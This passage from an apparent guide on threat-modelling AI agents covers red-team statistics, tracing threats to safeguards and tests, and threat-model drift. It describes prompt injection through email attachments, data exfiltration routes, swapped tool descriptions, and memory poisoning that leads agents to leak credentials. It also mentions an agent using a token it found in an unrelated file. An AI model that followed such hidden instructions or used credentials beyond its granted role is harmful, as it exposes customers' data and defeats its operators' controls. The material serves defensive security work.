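| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, a suite of 313 prompts will produce no failures 73% of the time.

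The limit also depends on counting every failure. One failure in 300 runs raises it to about 1.6%. If the team repeats the batch until one has no failures, the 1% limit no longer applies.

The team also can't count every attempt as a separate trial. If it writes 60 emails and runs each one five times, it has 300 runs but only 60 different attacks. If the wording decides whether an attack works, the limit is closer to 3/60, or 5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar complications in the zero and near-zero results that AI developers publish. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. The paper adds that a "0%" reported without the number of runs may have been rounded down from a small number of failures.

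Combining two safeguards can also lead to an overestimate of their protection. Suppose a leak can happen only if the model follows a hidden instruction and a separate filter also misses it, and each safeguard has passed 300 tests. Multiplying their 1% bounds gives 0.01%, but only if the two fail independently, and the same strange email might cause both to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that adds the tests together and doesn't assume independence. Here it gives 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 50 times as high.

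### Why attackers break the independence assumption

The formula treats the test runs as a random sample of what the agent will face. That assumption can be reasonable for accidents if the company draws its test emails from ordinary customer requests, but an attacker looks for the attempts most likely to work and learns from those that fail.

Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time in tests. Agent A has a 1% chance of failing against any attack. Agent B always fails against one attack in a hundred and never against the others. The test results look the same, but an attacker who discovers Agent B's weakness can exploit it every time. A determined attacker could therefore succeed more often than the 63% figure suggests. The figure could also be too high, because sending Agent B 100 copies of an email it can handle would achieve nothing.

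The company can make it harder to search for a weakness by suspending an account after the first blocked attempt. An attacker would then need 100 accounts to try 100 emails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* argues that a clean record limits the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of the harm that failures cause.

A team that reports a result such as "no failures in 300 runs" should also explain how it chose the attacks and what it counted as a failure.

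### One complete trace

Once a team has dozens of threats and hundreds of tests, it needs a record of which test belongs to which threat. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) explains that software can sometimes recover missing links between requirements and tests, but existing methods need either a shared vocabulary between the two or labelled examples. A requirement about privacy and a test of an email tool may have no words in common, so it is safer to record each link when writing the test.

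One such record could cover the theft of customer data from the booking service, which MATRA scored 9 without safeguards and 3 with them. In this example, the threat, routes and safeguards come from Van hamme and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement R4 | The agent never gives one customer's records to another customer or an outsider |
| Threat T6 | A customer hides instructions in an email attachment, and the agent sends out other customers' records |
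| Worst credible case | The attacker obtains every customer's details and bookings, and nobody can make them secret again |
| Safeguards | S1: a container without network access; S2: an email allow-list; S3: output sanitisation, which removes suspicious links and images from replies |
| Verification cases | V1 to V5, below |
| Residual risk | The model may still follow the hidden instructions, and the sanitiser may miss a new way of encoding data |
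| Owner | The developer, who has accepted this risk in writing |

The developer needs a test for each route the data could take. The test database contains invented customers, so a failed test harms nobody.

| Test | Route and safeguard | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | `curl`, blocked by S1 | Sends a request from inside the container to a test server | The server's log shows no request |
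| V2 | Email, blocked by S2 | Calls the email tool with an unapproved address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields | The mail server's log shows no message sent |
| V3 | Image that Telegram fetches automatically, blocked by S3 | Puts a customer's record in an image address, first as plain text and then encoded, and opens the reply in Telegram | The test server's log shows no request |
| V4 | Link that the developer would have to click, blocked by S3 | Does the same with an ordinary link | The delivered reply contains no working link |
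| V5 | The whole attack, with all safeguards on | Sends 300 emails with varied hidden instructions | No customer data leaves by any route |

V1 to V4 test fixed rules, so the tester can skip the model and run each variation once. V5 tests the complete system, and the tester should also count how often the model tries to send data out, even if the safeguards block every attempt. Searching outgoing traffic for customers' names isn't enough for V5, because the agent might encode them, so the tester has to examine every outgoing message and request.

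### Rules for a complete record

With the record in this form, a short program can check it against three rules:

1. Every serious threat has a safeguard on each known route.
2. Every safeguard has a verification case that it has passed.
3. Every tool the agent can call appears in at least one threat.

The first rule has to mention routes, because otherwise the container and V1 alone would satisfy it and leave the email route open. For the third rule, the program should get its list of tools from the agent's live configuration, because a design document may omit tools added later.

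*TRACE* (2026), a threat-modelling method for distributed organisations, also requires the goal at the top of each attack tree to link to a ranked threat, and the lowest nodes to link to facts or stated assumptions. Each recommendation must link to what it protects or prevents. Language models help maintain these links, but their work is provisional until a person reviews it. The paper describes models as unreliable at tasks including judging severity.

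Some companies also have to show their safeguards to an auditor. Schneider extends the trace to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents with about fifty requirements. In May 2026, OWASP published a table that matches its ten agent risks to those requirements, with the warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". OWASP also listed eight gaps in the standard, including the lack of any requirement that covers a kill switch for a compromised agent. Schneider advises teams to record the threat behind any safeguard that the standard doesn't require, so that nobody removes it later to match the standard.

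### What complete links can hide

The trace for the booking service passes all three rules but has a serious gap. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes answering customers. If the allow-list contains customers' addresses, the attacker's address is on it, and the hidden instructions can direct the agent to include other people's records in its reply. V2 would still pass because it tests only unapproved addresses.

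Van hamme and colleagues rate the email route Low, which makes sense only if the list excludes the attacker, but then the agent can't answer that customer's emails. The developer could instead restrict the agent's database access to the records of whoever wrote the email. A better version of V2 would send the attack from an approved address and check whether the reply contains anyone else's data.

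One way to find weak tests is to switch off the safeguard and rerun the test. If the test still passes, it doesn't depend on the safeguard. This would expose a refund test in which the model never attempts a large payment, but it would miss the problem with V2, because V2 fails as it should when the allow-list is off.

Schneider therefore also asks what happens if someone bypasses a safeguard, configures it badly or adapts to it. One of his examples is a program that compares a tool's description with the version the company approved. The program catches an attacker who changes the description, but not a supplier who changes what the tool does and leaves the description alone. A test that altered only the description would give the company false confidence.

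Missing threats are harder to find because there is nothing in the record to check. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that an attack tree can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues the analyst consults. When someone discovers a new technique, the tree at least makes it easy to see which objectives and harms that technique affects.

Tests can reveal some missing threats if they check for more than the forbidden side effect. Ma and colleagues had their judge score each run for any unsafe behaviour as well as the intended harm. In about 14% of the cases where the intended attack failed all three times, the agent did something else unsafe. The refund company could look for such behaviour by comparing the whole test system before and after each run, as DamageFlow does. A test for large refunds might then reveal that the agent had closed the customer's account.

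Published tests are an incomplete guide to what other threats to look for. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. Attacks that persist for a long time, exploit the relationship between people and agents, or involve complex groups of agents received less attention. The researchers caution that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field. Still, a team that copies its threat list from such studies may also copy their gaps, and checks on the team's record would not reveal them.

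## How far do threat models drift from the product, and why?

A record that links every threat to a safeguard and a test can be complete when an agent launches and wrong a month later, even if nobody has touched it. Drift is a growing difference between the threat model and the product, either as specified or as it runs. It can take three forms:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Example for the refund agent |
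|---|---|---|
| The specification | The threat model | The product team lets customers attach receipts, and nobody asks what a hostile attachment could do |
| The threat model | The code | The security team adds a daily refund limit, and nobody builds it |
| The running system | Both documents | The billing provider lets existing keys change customers' bank details |

A reviewer can find the overlooked receipts by comparing the threat model with the new specification, and the missing limit by comparing it with the code. Comparing the threat model with the specification wouldn't reveal the billing key's wider access, because both still describe the old key.

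### New features, old threat models

Encrypted messaging apps are a well-studied example of products that outgrew their threat models. Their designers planned mainly for an eavesdropper on the network, including the messaging company itself, and treated the phone as safe because its owner usually keeps hold of it. The companies then added desktop versions, but a family may share a laptop, an employer's administrators may control it, and border officials may copy its contents.

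In *Threat Models over Space and Time*, Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues (2023) tested what an attacker could do after brief access to a victim's laptop. They copied each app's files to a second laptop and started the app there.

| App | What the attacker could do with the copy |
|---|---|
| Signal | Read the victim's messages and send new ones in the victim's name |
| WhatsApp | The same, although linked computers expire and the phone shows an alert about new ones |
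| Telegram | Pose as the victim and start new secret chats, but not follow existing ones |
| Element | See whom the victim had talked to and when, but not send or receive messages |
| Viber | Nothing, because the copy closed immediately |
| Wickr Me | Nothing, because the copy didn't work |

Signal did worst, because the researchers could reconnect their copy even after unlinking the laptop from the account. This was possible partly because Signal stored the key to its message database in plain text. A desktop version can avoid this weakness, as Viber's did by requiring the phone to authorise each computer.

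The results show that some protections had not kept up with the product, but they don't show that the companies overlooked the threats. People had discussed Signal's plain-text key in its public forums since 2017, and many messaging companies consider the security of the user's device outside their scope. WhatsApp's design accounted for an attacker at the computer, but its protection was weak. Some of these weaknesses may therefore be risks the companies knowingly accepted. An outsider can't tell whether a company accepted a risk or overlooked it without seeing its threat model.

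A process for updating threat models doesn't guarantee that they stay current. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) reports interviews with 11 security experts who work on systems in which software controls machinery, such as cars and industrial plants. Eight had some process for updating a threat model when the system changed. One said they never reviewed theirs. Another saw no need for a process because they weren't involved in the businesses whose systems they analysed. A third said carmakers can't update threat models properly because they don't know all the threats in their suppliers' parts.

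The eight processes had little in common, ranging from a questionnaire to a thorough reassessment. Some participants admitted that they updated threat models only as a formality, to get a system to the next stage of development. Fewer than eight may therefore keep their threat models current, though the paper doesn't give the number who updated them only as a formality. This may also explain why the abstract states that practitioners often leave threat models of modified systems out of date, although the results report that most participants update them.

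A reliable rate of drift can't be estimated from eleven volunteers at nine organisations, and nobody compared their documents with their systems. The researchers gave some participants a sample system, hoping to study the threat models they produced for it, but the participants declined, partly because the work would take too long.

### Safeguards that nobody built

The evidence on the gap between threat models and code is better, although it comes from a single company. At Dropbox, a security review of a new feature produces a threat model with a list of agreed protections. Engineers then write the feature and submit it as one or more code changes, which colleagues review before release. Breitenbach and Mishra (2026), in *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap*, looked for the code that implemented each of the 150 design reviews from the previous year and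 a half.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Implementing code changes that linked back to the design review | 12% |
| Design reviews that semantic search matched to their code | 80% |
| Connections that only semantic search could recover | 69% |
| Code changes opened within two weeks of the review (79 verified pairs) | 29% |
| Code changes opened more than a month after the review (79 verified pairs) | 54% |
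| Median delay between review and code change | About five weeks |
| Design reviews filed after engineers had built the code | About 15% |

Semantic search compares documents by meaning, so it can match a review to its code even if neither mentions the other. The longest delays exceeded 11 months.

These figures help explain how a team loses track of a safeguard. By the time someone reviews the code, the security discussion is typically more than a month old, and the code change rarely links to it. The reviewer sees a feature that works and may approve it without knowing what the threat model required. An automated scanner can detect that a login check exists, but not whether the security review required a stricter one. The Dropbox paper also questions whether reminders would help for long, because engineers comply with them less over time.

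A missing link doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since an engineer may build everything the review required and forget to cite it. More worryingly, Breitenbach and Mishra found security incidents whose root cause was a requirement that the design review had documented but the code didn't enforce. They say these requirements were straightforward, not rare edge cases, but they don't give the number of incidents or the share of all requirements that engineers never built. They also report, again without a count, that code reviewers who had the threat model found missing controls in code that otherwise worked correctly.

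In roughly 15% of cases, or about 22 reviews, the threat model came after the code. Many of these reviews took place shortly before a wider launch, when changing the design is likely to take a lot of work.

The study covers ordinary software. Breitenbach and Mishra work for Dropbox and use the results to promote Dash, the company's search product, which matched the reviews to code. The 80% is a share of reviews, while the 12% is a share of code changes. The delays come from 79 verified pairs, although the search matched about 120 reviews. Breitenbach and Mishra don't explain how they chose the 79 or how often the search picked the wrong code. Some of the 30 or so unmatched reviews may concern features that Dropbox never built.

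In *Secure Software Development in the Era of Fluid Multi-party Open Software*, Pashchenko, Scandariato and colleagues (2021) had described the same problem without measuring it. They argue that teams often abandon design documents once coding starts, because the code gradually departs from the plan. They add that developers choose outside components without central oversight and may break security requirements they don't know about.

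### Changes that leave no code to review

Dropbox could at least start from a code change. An agent's behaviour also depends on text, permissions and models that may be outside the company's code. Each of these can change and leave part of the threat model wrong:

| Change | Threat-model entry that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A supplier edits a tool's description on an outside server | The assumption that the approved tool still does what the reviewer read |
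| A credential gains new powers | Its row in the inventory of permissions, and therefore the blast radius and the worst credible case |
| A provider releases a new model version | Likelihood ratings and any verification case that involves the model |
| Someone revises the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model | Safeguards that consist of instructions, and the assumption about who can edit them |
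| Someone connects a new data source, or the agent saves notes to memory | The data-flow diagram and its trust boundaries |

A company can store its prompts and model name alongside its code so that edits to them show up in code review, but that doesn't help with changes a supplier makes.

### Tools that change after approval

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a supplier can alter what an agent does by editing a few sentences. The agent's list of tools would look the same, and the completeness checks on the team's record would still pass. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, notes that current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

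 *MCP-38* also describes how an attacker could exploit this, by offering a harmless tool for review and swapping in a hostile description afterwards.

Suppliers change their tools often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. A corrected spelling mistake in a description would count as silent, so this figure is a poor measure of danger. The more serious cases are the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user can distinguish a migration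 from a takeover.

The 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. About three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Extrapolating from a daily rate therefore overstates how many servers change in a month. About 1.5% of servers changed on a typical day, which would compound to 36% in a month if each change affected a new server. The true figure is about a third of that because the same servers change repeatedly.

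Both studies measure the registry's entries, where a description has at most 100 characters. The registry doesn't record the longer tool descriptions that a model reads, which come from the server itself. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring changes in what a model reads, by comparing published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's published history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

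Pinning a tool, which means setting software to keep using one particular version of it, doesn't always keep the tool's behaviour the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 real servers over 11 weeks. Seven departed from their recorded responses even though their versions were pinned. Three of the seven changed after a reinstall of the same version, perhaps because something the tool depended on had changed.

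Even well-meant edits can make an agent more prone to mistakes. After Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers, performance on the same tasks fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Real updates may have a larger or smaller effect, but a likelihood rating based on the old tools is no longer reliable. Routine changes are probably a more common problem than sabotage. Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious tool descriptions, though it would have missed disguised ones.

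### A key that gained new powers

In one documented case, a Google credential became more powerful without any change to the code that used it. For years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, and instructed them to paste a Maps key into a web page. The key identified the customer's project for billing.

Google later launched an interface to its Gemini models that accepted the same kind of key. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that once anyone enabled Gemini for a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys could also access it. Google sent no warning. A stranger could copy a key from a public web page, read files that the company had uploaded to Gemini and run up the company's bill. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, searched a web archive from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this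 access. One was on a Google product's website and had been public since at least February 2023.

Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug a week later. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys, and Google planned to have it reject all standard keys by September 2026.

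PocketOS's token was too powerful from the start, so a careful inventory could have caught it. A Maps key would have passed that inventory and become dangerous later, perhaps when a colleague enabled Gemini for an unrelated prototype. The colleague had no obvious reason to think about a key on an old web page. The Maps keys were used on websites, but an agent's credentials can gain access in the same way.

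### New models and new instructions

A provider can release a new model without anyone at the company using it changing anything. *Recursive Governance* points out that ordinary change control won't catch this, because the release happens outside the company.

A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, are the paper's firm evidence that safety can get worse. In the booking-service trace, the results of V1 to V4 would still hold after a change of model because those tests do not involve the model. V5's 300 clean runs would no longer show that the whole system is safe.

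A model's behaviour may change without a new version number. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure as the likely cause, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

Companies can cause similar problems themselves by training a model further on their own examples. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that training for one task may change what the model refuses to do in other tasks.

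*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to measure how much an update changes an agent's decisions:

```
D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes
    for the same request
```

Suppose the refund company runs 1,000 saved requests through both versions, and in 30 of them the new version pays where the old one asked an employee. If both versions take the same action on the other 970, D is 3%. D would not count a refund that grew from $40 to $400, because both versions paid. It also doesn't distinguish improvements from failures, so someone has to review the 30 requests.

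A revised system prompt can have effects that its author didn't expect. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude Code less wordy. Anthropic reports that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent worse at programming, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. InfoQ (2026) attributes the delay in finding this and two other faults partly to staff using different builds from the public, and partly to tests too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. An edit could also weaken a safety instruction without anyone noticing at first.

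Sometimes a prompt edit is unauthorised. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change, bypassing the company's review process for prompts. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. A threat model that assumed every prompt edit went through review would have been wrong.

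### New data and saved notes

The refund agent's threat model assumes that only staff can edit the refund policies. With a few clicks in a settings page, an employee could connect a second folder that customers can upload to. The diagram would still show the policy folder as trusted, and tests that planted hostile text only in emails would not cover the new route.

An agent with memory can drift from its threat model even if nobody at the company changes anything. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a "convention" planted in memory led agents to leak credentials although their code, model and system prompt stayed the same. Results from tests that start with an empty memory may therefore not apply to an agent that has been saving notes for months.

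### No drift rate for agent products

No published study appears to have measured how often the threat models of agent products fall out of date. Dropbox's figures can't fill the gap because they start from code changes, and many changes to an agent don't involve changing code.

In Chen and colleagues' sample of 59 tools, about 12% changed their responses within 11 weeks. If an agent used ten outside tools and each had an independent 12% chance of changing, the chance that at least one would change in that time would be about 72% (1 − 0.88^10). This is a rough guess, because the sample is small and tools on the same server may well change together, which would lower the figure. It also covers only the chance that the company would have something to check. Many changes would have no bearing on any threat, and the share of checks that would find an outdated threat model is unknown.

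## How can a change in requirements update the threat model?

A company writes its own requirements, so it can check a new one against the threat model before anyone builds it, whereas it may never hear that a supplier has edited a tool. To check a requirement quickly, it needs the recorded links between requirements, threats, safeguards and tests. Without them, somebody would have to reread the whole threat model for every change, and few teams would keep doing that.

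### From a new requirement to a recorded decision

The update takes six steps:

1. Detect the change, and write down what the agent will be able to do that it couldn't do before.
2. Find the linked threats. A new requirement has no links yet, so the team also searches for every threat and safeguard that involves the same tool, credential or data.
3. Recompute the agent's reach and the worst credible case, using the credentials the agent will really hold.
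4. Revise the safeguards. If none of them reduces the risk enough, the team goes back and changes or drops the requirement.
5. Rerun the tests for every safeguard that changed, and test the new feature with all the safeguards switched on.
6. Record the decision, including who accepted the remaining risk and what would reopen the question.

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, a security firm's guide for clients whose threat models it has written, tells teams to finish this work before they merge a significant change into the product's code. Teams that review designs before building should do it during the design review and again before they count the change as complete. The second check is useful because the code may arrive weeks after the review, as it typically did at Dropbox.

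### Which changes should start an update?

Trail of Bits lists four triggers for updating a threat model. One involves trust zones, which are groups of components where anyone who gains access to one effectively gains access to the rest.

| The change adds | What the team updates |
|---|---|
| A component, such as a module or an outside service | The list of components, the new data flows, and the ways someone could gain access |
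| A trust zone, such as a new network segment | The zone each component belongs to, and the connections between zones |
| An actor, such as a new user role | The list of actors, and what each one should be able to reach |
| A connection between trust zones | The connection's encryption and login checks, and who can now use it |

While a product is still changing, the firm recommends that clients keep four things current: the trust zones, the threat actors, the connections between zones and the security assumptions. It doesn't expect them to maintain every table in its reports. This is sensible, because a team is more likely to maintain a short document.

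An agent can become more dangerous without setting off any of the four triggers. Suppose an agent that could only read a database must now change records in it. The agent, database, connection and user all existed before, so a hurried reviewer could answer "no" to all four questions, though a careful one might treat the new database privilege as a new trust zone. For agents, a team should therefore also update the threat model when a requirement calls for a new kind of side effect, even through an existing tool, or when someone relaxes an approval rule. It should do the same when the agent's tools, credentials, model, standing instructions, data sources or memory change, even if the company's own code does not.

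The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote mainly for smaller companies, also calls for a new assessment after an incident or a major change of supplier or deployment environment. It suggests that teams record their triggers for reassessment in the threat model.

Apache Magpie (2026), an open-source framework that helps software maintainers use agents for work such as handling security reports, has published its own list of triggers for revising its threat model. Its maintainers revise the model when a component changes what it trusts or what it runs outside the sandbox, when the agent's permission settings change, and when somebody reports a problem that they can't classify using the threat model. This last trigger works even if nobody noticed the change that caused the problem.

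### The booking agent has to cancel bookings

The booking service from the MATRA case study shows how a new requirement can undo a safeguard. Its developer asked the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent left "unpaid" out of the database command. A read-only database role reduced this threat's score from 6 to 3.

Suppose the developer adopts the read-only role and later adds a requirement, R7: "On request, the agent cancels unpaid bookings older than 90 days." The agent can't do this with that role. Van hamme and colleagues don't discuss the conflict, although this task is the request that goes wrong in their example.

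The specification and the threat model are each consistent alone, so the contradiction appears only when someone reads them together. The specification describes a task, and nothing else in it forbids that task. The threat model names a threat, a safeguard and a test that the safeguard passes, so it would also satisfy the completeness rules for the trace.

If nobody does, the developer will probably discover the problem when the database rejects the agent's command. The quickest fix is to give the agent full write access again. The feature then works, but the threat model still lists a read-only role and a score of 3. The developer could find the conflict earlier by testing R7 with the agent's own database role. A test that used an administrator's account would pass despite the conflict.

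#### Checking the requirement and the reach

R7 itself has a flaw. The faulty command in the case study counts a booking's age from the day the customer made it. If a customer booked four months ago for next week and plans to pay on arrival, the booking is unpaid and more than 90 days old, so an agent that followed R7 perfectly would cancel it. The developer should change the requirement to cover bookings that are still unpaid 90 days after payment was due.

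The developer then has to check what the agent can reach. In the case study, the agent's workspace contains a settings file with the password to the live database. If the agent can read this file, it could use the password to get around a read-only role, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. The role, or anything that replaces it, limits the agent only if the developer moves the password out of the agent's reach.

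#### A narrower way to write

The developer could keep the agent's direct access read-only and let it call one new function, `propose_cancellation`. The function finds the overdue bookings, saves a list of the oldest 50 and changes nothing. The developer reads the list on a web page that requires a code from their phone, so the agent can't approve it. After approval, a second function, which the agent has no permission to run, executes this command:

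```
UPDATE bookings
SET    status = 'cancelled'
WHERE  id IN (SELECT booking_id FROM approved_list)
  AND  payment_status = 'unpaid'
  AND  payment_due < now() - interval '90 days';
```

The developer writes the "unpaid" condition once, and the agent can't leave it out. The command checks the conditions again in case a customer has paid since the first function made the list. The second function can't cancel more than 50 bookings a day, because a limit on each batch wouldn't stop a long series of batches. The booking site waits a day before notifying customers, which gives the developer time to reverse a mistake.

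Van hamme and colleagues suggest a simpler form of review, in which the database makes the change provisionally and a person confirms it before it becomes final. But PostgreSQL, the database in the case study, keeps the affected records locked until the person responds. If the developer went to lunch, the payment process couldn't update those bookings until the developer came back. Saving a list first avoids the long wait.

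PostgreSQL also lets every database role run a new function unless the developer revokes that permission. If the developer forgot, the agent could run the second function itself.

#### The revised record

The new design changes most of the threat's entry:

| | With the read-only role | With the cancellation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The agent's faulty command cancels paid bookings | The agent misreads a request, or follows text in a customer's email, and proposes cancellations that the developer wrongly approves |
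| Worst credible case | No bookings change, as long as the agent can't get another password | 50 unpaid bookings cancelled in a day, with wrong notices sent if nobody notices in time |
| Safeguards | Read-only role | Read-only role for direct commands, fixed conditions, daily limit, approval, delayed notices |

The worst credible case is now worse than with the read-only role alone, because the agent can contribute to a real change. An attacker who sends a hostile email also has a new way to cause harm. The developer has to decide whether the feature is worth the added risk. They could instead keep the old role and cancel overdue bookings by hand, using a list from the agent.

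The score needs more thought than a quick update allows. The first two rows below show the published scores, and the ratings in the last two are illustrative.

| Configuration | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full write access | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Read-only role | Low | High | 3 |
| Cancellation functions, and the developer reads each list | Low | Moderate | 2 |
| Cancellation functions, and the developer approves without reading | Moderate | Moderate | 4 |

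If the developer left the impact at High, the last row would score 6, the same as full write access, although the agent could now affect at most 50 unpaid bookings a day. The developer therefore has to rate both impact and likelihood again. The read-only role scores 3 only because it keeps the High impact of a harm it prevents, so the 2 in the third row doesn't show that the functions are safer. Since people often approve requests without reading them, the developer should record a score of 2 to 4.

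The old test for the read-only role survives as C1, and the new functions need six more:

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Uses the agent's role to change, add and delete bookings directly | The database refuses every command |
| C2 | Requests a list from test data that mixes overdue, paid and recent bookings | The list contains only overdue, unpaid bookings, and no booking changes |
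| C3 | Creates 51 overdue bookings and approves two lists on the same day | No more than 50 bookings change |
| C4 | Tries to run the second function with the agent's role | The database refuses |
| C5 | Marks a listed booking as paid just before approving the list | That booking stays active |
| C6 | Sends the agent 300 varied requests and customer emails, some of them hostile | No booking changes without approval |
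| C7 | Asks the agent for a cancellation and approves the list | The listed bookings change to "cancelled" |

Only C6 and C7 involve the model. In C6, the tester should also count how often the agent proposes a list nobody asked for, because it is up to the developer to reject each one. C7 checks that the safeguards still allow the task in R7.

Trail of Bits advises teams to record why they chose one remedy over another, or why they accepted a risk. Here the record should include why the developer rejected full write access and manual cancellation. It should also list changes that would require revisiting the decision, such as a request to raise the limit of 50.

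### Threat models stored beside the code

The booking developer caught this conflict by comparing two documents. Software can do some of that comparison if the threat model is structured text stored with the code. Developers can then also see every edit to the threat model and review it like any other change.

threatcl, which makes an open-source tool for this, demonstrates it with a fictional company that tracks vehicle fleets. One text file contains the whole threat model, and the tool draws the data-flow diagram from it. If someone edits the file but forgets to update the saved diagram, an automatic check fails. In a similar system by inesmartins, in *Automatic Threat Modeling with pytm and Github Actions*, the threat model consists of Python files, and an automatic process updates the report when a proposed change touches them. Neither of these mechanisms helps if the product changes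 and nobody edits the threat model.

threatcl's demonstration also includes a release check with eleven rules. The build fails if, for example, a high-severity threat has no working safeguard, a safeguard has no owner, or a critical boundary has no negative test, meaning one that confirms that a forbidden action fails. A developer who deletes the link to such a test can't merge the change until they restore it or write an exemption into the separate policy file that contains the rules. Reviewers can see the exemption and the reason for it.

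These rules give the same result every time, so a team can safely let them block a release. But they check only the threat-model file. That file may still list a safeguard as working after someone has deleted its code, or link to a test that would pass without the safeguard.

None of the rules that threatcl describes compares a requirement with a safeguard. A team could add one by recording both in the same vocabulary:

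```
requirement R7 { needs   = "update bookings" }
safeguard   S4 { forbids = "update bookings" }
```

A short program could then stop the build whenever a requirement needs something that a safeguard forbids. This would have caught the booking conflict before anyone wrote code. The check works only if people use the terms consistently. If one entry had "cancel bookings" and the other "update bookings", the program would find no match.

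### Comparing threat models derived from the product

Since people forget to edit the file, some tools build the threat model from the product itself. *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling* (Ravindra, 2026), a USENIX talk, describes deriving threat models automatically from code, infrastructure and configuration, then comparing each with the one before. The comparison reports changes in trust boundaries, privileges, sensitive data flows and the places an attacker could reach. It can reveal a risky change that introduces no ordinary vulnerability, such as an agent's database role gaining write access. *threat-model-analyst* (2026), a set of instructions for AI programming assistants, uses an earlier threat model as its baseline and sorts threats into new, resolved and still present.

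According to its abstract, the talk includes real examples, but the abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) doubt that a complete threat model can be derived from code, because developers don't record some of their choices and the code doesn't include operating procedures.

This makes it easy to mistake an error for a design decision. Suppose the developer restores the agent's full write access. The next derived model will include a data flow from the agent to the bookings table, and the comparison will report it as new. If the developer dismisses that alert, the write access becomes part of the baseline. Later comparisons will find no difference, and the diagram will show the mistake as if it were intended.

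A derived model should therefore be compared with both its predecessor and a statement of what people want. Magpie's threat model keeps inferred claims separate from stated ones by labelling the source of each claim. The source may be the project's documents, a maintainer's recorded answer, a cautious assumption, or inference from the code. Nobody may use an inferred claim to dismiss a security report. In the booking example, "the agent may change any booking" would be labelled "inferred" until the developer confirmed or corrected it.

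Magpie's maintainers also tested their draft by checking how it would classify about 40 of the project's past reports and changes. Three of the draft's claims would have dismissed problems that the project had fixed. For example, one claim excluded the framework's development tools, although the project had fixed a flaw that let one tool follow links out of the sandbox. The maintainers narrowed all three claims, and two more were narrowed in a later review.

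The project's rules now require the same check for every proposed change to the threat model. If the new wording would dismiss a problem that the project once fixed, the maintainers can't adopt it until they narrow it. This is a good defence against updates that would dismiss known mistakes, but it can't reveal a kind of problem the project has never had. A small team could check changes against its own incidents and near misses.

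### Asking a language model about each change

A language model can compare a code change directly with the existing threat model. threatcl's drift check does this for every proposed change and comments on whether the threat model needs an update. It looks for problems such as a new interface missing from the threat model, a social security number field not listed as sensitive, or deleted code that implemented a safeguard. Each finding points to a file and line.

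By default, the check comments on the change but doesn't block it. If the change is too large to examine, the tool reports it as unassessed, so that nobody mistakes a lack of comments for approval. The threatcl project acknowledges that the result is a language model's judgement, and it has published no error rates.

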